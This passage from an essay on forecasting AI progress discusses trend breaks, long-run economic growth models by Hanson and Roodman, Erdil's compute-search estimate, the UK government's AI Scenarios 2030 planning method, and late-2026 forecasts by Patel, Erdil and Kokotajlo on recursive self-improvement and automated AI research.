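Using a different trend might not help much either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time with forecasts based on how much of a product factories have made so far. When one method predicted too much progress, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount.

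### An explicit chance of a break

The random walk allows for shocks like those in the historical data. To allow for a paradigm shift as well, a forecaster can add a yearly chance that the trend will end. If that chance is 5 percent, an illustrative figure, the trend has a 90 percent chance (0.95²) of lasting two years, a 60 percent chance of lasting ten and a 21 percent chance of lasting thirty. This quantifies the common view that a trend line predicts next year well but the 2050s poorly.

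The forecaster also has to say what happens after a break. Suppose that only one break can occur, and that progress afterwards is either three times as fast as before or a third as fast. The table shows how long it takes to reach a threshold that the unbroken trend would reach in ten or thirty years.

| Wait if the trend holds | Direction of breaks | 10% chance within | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
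| 10 years | Faster and slower equally likely | 6 years | 10 years | 21 years |
| 30 years | Faster and slower equally likely | 13 years | 30 years | 81 years |
| 30 years | Three quarters slower | 17 years | 47 years | 84 years |
| 30 years | Three quarters faster | 12 years | 24 years | 70 years |

When both directions are equally likely, the median doesn't move, because the breaks bring the date forward as often as they push it back. So not knowing what will happen isn't by itself a reason to expect a later date. The median moves only if one direction is more likely than the other, as in the last two rows.

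The range widens more on the late side, because a wait can't be shorter than zero but can be very long. In the ten-year example, the average wait rises to about eleven and a half years, so someone who reports an average date will sound more sceptical than someone who reports a median, even if they have the same forecast. If the breaks that slow progress stopped it for good instead, there would be a 20 percent chance of never reaching the threshold, and the median would still be ten years.

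Nobody has a good way to choose the 5 percent. AI Impacts' count of historical jumps leaves out changes of slope, and estimates from Lindy's law depend on which discovery they count from. The AI record is too short to settle the figure, because METR's trend has clearly steepened once in about seven years, which is compatible with a yearly chance of steepening anywhere from about 1 percent to about 50 percent.

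### Past transformations as data

A longer record should contain more breaks. Long before he polled AI experts in 2012, the economist Robin Hanson tried to estimate when the whole economy would next change its rate of growth. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used 54 estimates of world output over two million years. The preferred version describes them with three modes of steady exponential growth:

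| Mode | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years |

In this model, the economy has not yet reached a doubling time of 6.3 years because the change from farming to industry is still under way. Growth under farming was about 250 times as fast as under hunting, and growth under industry is about 140 times as fast as under farming. If the next mode of growth brought a similar increase, output would double every week or two.

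To estimate when the change would come, Hanson calculated when the industrial mode would end if it enlarged the economy as much as earlier modes had. He got 1976 and 1996, which had already passed, or 2072 if the growth of animal brains before humans counts as a mode. A different measure of a mode's growth gave 2067, 2075 and 2120.

Hanson also tested the model using only data up to 1900. It predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but output grew 37-fold. A simpler version, which added four exponentials together, predicted 35-fold growth. The preferred version estimated the industrial doubling time almost exactly but predicted that industry would become dominant around 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that the model predicted growth rates better than dates. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests"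 a much faster mode within the next century.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a single accelerating process instead of separate modes. In simplified form, with *Y* for world output,

growth rate of *Y* = *s* · *Y*<sup>*B*</sup> + *δ* + random shocks

The constant *s* reflects how much of its output society invests in future growth, and *δ* covers gradual losses or gains. The important number is *B*. Growth is exponential if *B* is zero, but if it is positive, a larger economy grows faster, for instance because more people have more ideas that everyone can use. Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55 from data going back to 10,000 BC.

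At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent, so the next doubling takes only about 68 percent as long. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. After that 19-year doubling, the next three would take about 13, 9 and 6 years, and an infinite number would fit into the 41 years to 2060. Roodman's median year for infinite output is earlier, 2047, because the fitted model's growth rate for today is higher than the actual rate.

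Output can't become infinite, and Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. The economy might grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse. In a version of the model where production uses up natural resources, output shoots up and then falls to zero.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. That date has just passed, with population growing by about 1 percent a year. Roodman's model has also overestimated growth since 1960, and it underestimated growth during the industrial revolution. Roodman points out in an essay for Open Philanthropy that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, though nobody can be sure that the current one will.

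Both models rest on very little evidence. Hanson has only two changes of mode within human history, and Roodman has 36 observations for twelve thousand years. Most of the early output figures are really population estimates, many of them little more than guesses, multiplied by an assumed income, which Roodman sets at $400 a head for 10,000 BC. Raising or lowering all the older figures moves Roodman's median only between 2043 and 2050, but this doesn't test for errors in how the estimates rise and fall over time. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* adds that the speed of modern growth could reflect either continuous acceleration or the arrival of a new mode.

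In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel doubted that a model with one variable and a few fixed parameters could describe something as varied as ten thousand years of economic history. Roodman largely accepted this in the discussion that followed. He agreed that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes and thought there was a significant chance that all of them were over. He also said the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might be no better than verbal argument. But he argued that anyone who gives his model even a small weight, alongside a conventional forecast of slow growth, has to take extreme outcomes more seriously.

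Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* argues that growth has sped up greatly over history, so even someone who distrusts all the detailed models should give some probability to its doing so again. This history can't be used to predict when advanced AI will arrive, because even a perfect record of past growth would contain no example of machines that do research.

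### Starting from what the goal requires

Trends are least useful for abilities that AI doesn't have yet, because there are no scores to extrapolate. Erdil's example is Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add about 0.7 percent to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu took the 20 percent of work exposed to language models, assumed that 23 percent of it would be worth automating, and multiplied by cost savings of about 15 percent. Erdil considers this a fair estimate for a better language model, but not for AI that can do entirely new tasks.

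For those tasks, Erdil starts from the human brain, which proves that a system with certain resources can do them. His estimate of the brain's computation matches Cotra's, and he adds that the brain learns from one lifetime of experience. Its learning algorithm must take up far less than 100 megabytes, since the genome has to contain it. In March 2025 he thought AI developers already had enough computing power and, for most tasks, enough data, but still lacked an algorithm as good as the brain's.

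Erdil treats finding it as a search of unknown length. Evolution found one with less than 10<sup>45</sup> operations, a limit he bases on thermodynamics. Developers had used somewhere between 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>30</sup> in total. He gave every factor of ten between their total and evolution's an equal chance of being the one in which they succeed. If they used a thousand times as much by 2030, they would cover three of the fifteen factors between 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>45</sup>:

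chance of success by 2030 = 3/15 = 20%

He halved this to 10 percent in case the model was wrong. But he thought the true chance was significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power. At the same pace, they would reach the middle of the range in the late 2030s.

The calculation gives a probability without requiring anyone to know the missing idea, but the result depends on uncertain assumptions. Starting the range at 10<sup>26</sup> lowers the probability from 20 percent to 16 percent, while ending the range at 10<sup>41</sup>, the biological anchors report's figure for evolution, raises the probability to 27 percent. Spreading the chance evenly over factors of ten is also just a way of expressing ignorance.

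Erdil's reasoning has done better at predicting the order in which abilities arrive. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine sight and movement but very little time to refine scientific reasoning, so people are probably not very efficient at it. He therefore expected science to be relatively exposed to automation, while an influential study had treated jobs that require scientific skills as less exposed to language models. The mathematical results of 2026 fit his view, and a forecaster would not have expected them from a chart of what AI could do in 2024.

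### Scenarios without probabilities

The British government's main published attempt to plan for AI doesn't give a forecast at all. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures and deliberately leaves out how likely each one is. They follow three paths for AI capabilities:

| Progress by 2030 | What AI can do | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Slows | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |
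| Continues | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
| Takes off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off |

Scenarios on the same path differ in other ways. Progress slows in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but in Open Frontier many more organisations use AI, more people lose their jobs and security measures fail to contain many of the harms.

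The office developed the method for an earlier set in 2023, with more than 70 experts. They identified five important uncertainties, such as safety and international relations, and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, combinations. The team removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they considered most varied and informative. The 2026 set adds a sixth uncertainty, the effect on jobs, which the first set treated as part of how widely people use AI.

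A government department can test a plan against these scenarios. A training scheme for office workers might look sensible in Augmented Growth, where people work alongside AI and new jobs appear, but useless in Transformation Economy, where businesses no longer need people for most tasks. Officials learn which assumption the plan depends on without having to agree on a date.

But they still have to decide how much to spend on each possibility, and they can't do that without some idea of the odds. If they don't discuss probabilities openly, they will probably prepare for whichever scenario feels most familiar. The method can't include a surprise that none of the experts thought of, since they build every scenario from uncertainties they have already named. Scenarios also go out of date quickly. The office published its 2023 set in April 2025 and replaced it fourteen months later. METR's time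 horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to about 12 hours in February 2026.

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts roughly as defence planners use contingencies. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and would have enormous consequences. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasts to show how the odds would change with different decisions. A minister who knows only that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening can't tell whether a particular policy would raise or lower that chance.

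### Indicators and revision

A forecaster who can't foresee a break in a trend can still try to notice it early. If the trend has a 5 percent chance of breaking each year, the chance that it has broken since a check three months ago is only about 1.3 percent. Someone who updates every quarter therefore rarely relies on a broken trend for long, provided they can recognise the break when it comes.

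Sarma and colleagues suggest naming in advance the events that would force a revision. Two of their examples are AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revisit any plan that assumes advanced AI is far off. They think yearly reviews would be too slow if either happened in the late 2020s. They also recommend following several imperfect indicators at once, including tests that developers haven't seen and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them.

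It can take a long time, however, to tell a break in a trend from noise. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the logarithm of transistor costs fell by an average of 0.50 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.24. Under that trend, a fall of 0.25 or less would happen by chance in about 15 percent of years, so one such year would be weak evidence that the rate had halved. Four years averaging 0.25 or less would happen by chance about 2 percent of the time. AI researchers get results more often than once a year, which helps, but they also keep replacing their tests as models master them.

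Frequent revision also helps expose a forecaster's mistakes. Someone who expects to move their date earlier next month should move it now. If a forecaster uses evidence well, the chance that an estimate of 10 percent will ever climb to 50 percent is at most one in five. Such a forecaster will therefore sometimes make large revisions, but a long series of them in the same direction suggests that the original range was too narrow. Expert surveys show signs of this. The median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey, and forecasts made by other methods have mostly moved earlier too.

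Some decisions can't wait for indicators. A company can change its research plans in a week, but a country that needs new power stations or a different school curriculum has to commit to them years before it knows which forecast was right.

### Two forecasts from November 2026

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

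Part of his evidence is about how AI companies use AI themselves. Besides METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up, he cites Anthropic's own estimate that Claude led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Over the summer, the OpenAI researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to more than $7,000. These figures measure how much work companies give to AI, which is only loosely related to how much faster the research goes.

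Mathematics influenced Patel more. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI can prove theorems but shows little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that AI companies don't need those abilities. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, whereas a company mainly wants to know which change makes training work better, and deep learning has advanced without much new theory. He thinks many of these changes can be found through persistence and wide reading, and reports a friend's argument that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining ideas they already had.

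This argument is strong for improvements within the present paradigm, but weaker if AI needs a concept that nobody has yet. Patel (2026) also still has his earlier doubts. In a follow-up discussion, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he holds that models lack basic abilities to learn and that this makes them less productive in ordinary office jobs.

Two weeks after Patel's essay, Erdil, by then a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed the same developments with Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on *AI 2027*. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50 percent. In the conversation itself, Erdil puts the chance at 10 to 20 percent over three years. His median date for full automation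 is 2040.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether recursive self-improvement with a fixed number of chips would produce something like ten years of progress in six months or soon run out. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies high confidence in the first outcome, while Kokotajlo thinks a large acceleration is more likely than not. Nobody has measured how long such self-improvement would last, so they can accept the same recent data and still disagree.

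Erdil's forecast also includes an explicit chance of a break, which makes the yearly chance higher at first. An intelligence explosion and full automation are not quite the same event, but if we treat them as one, 20 percent before 2029 and 50 percent by 2040 imply a chance of roughly 10 percent a year for the next two years and only about 4 percent a year after that. This makes sense for someone who thinks the feedback will either take hold soon or prove too weak, in which case progress will be slower. Readers need both figures to see that Erdil gives a one-in-five chance of it happening more than a decade before 2040, but considers a date after 2040 as likely as one before it.

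Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between 20 and 50 percent matters less than it seems, because either figure is high enough to require a serious plan. They also made checkable predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate their research that year. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.
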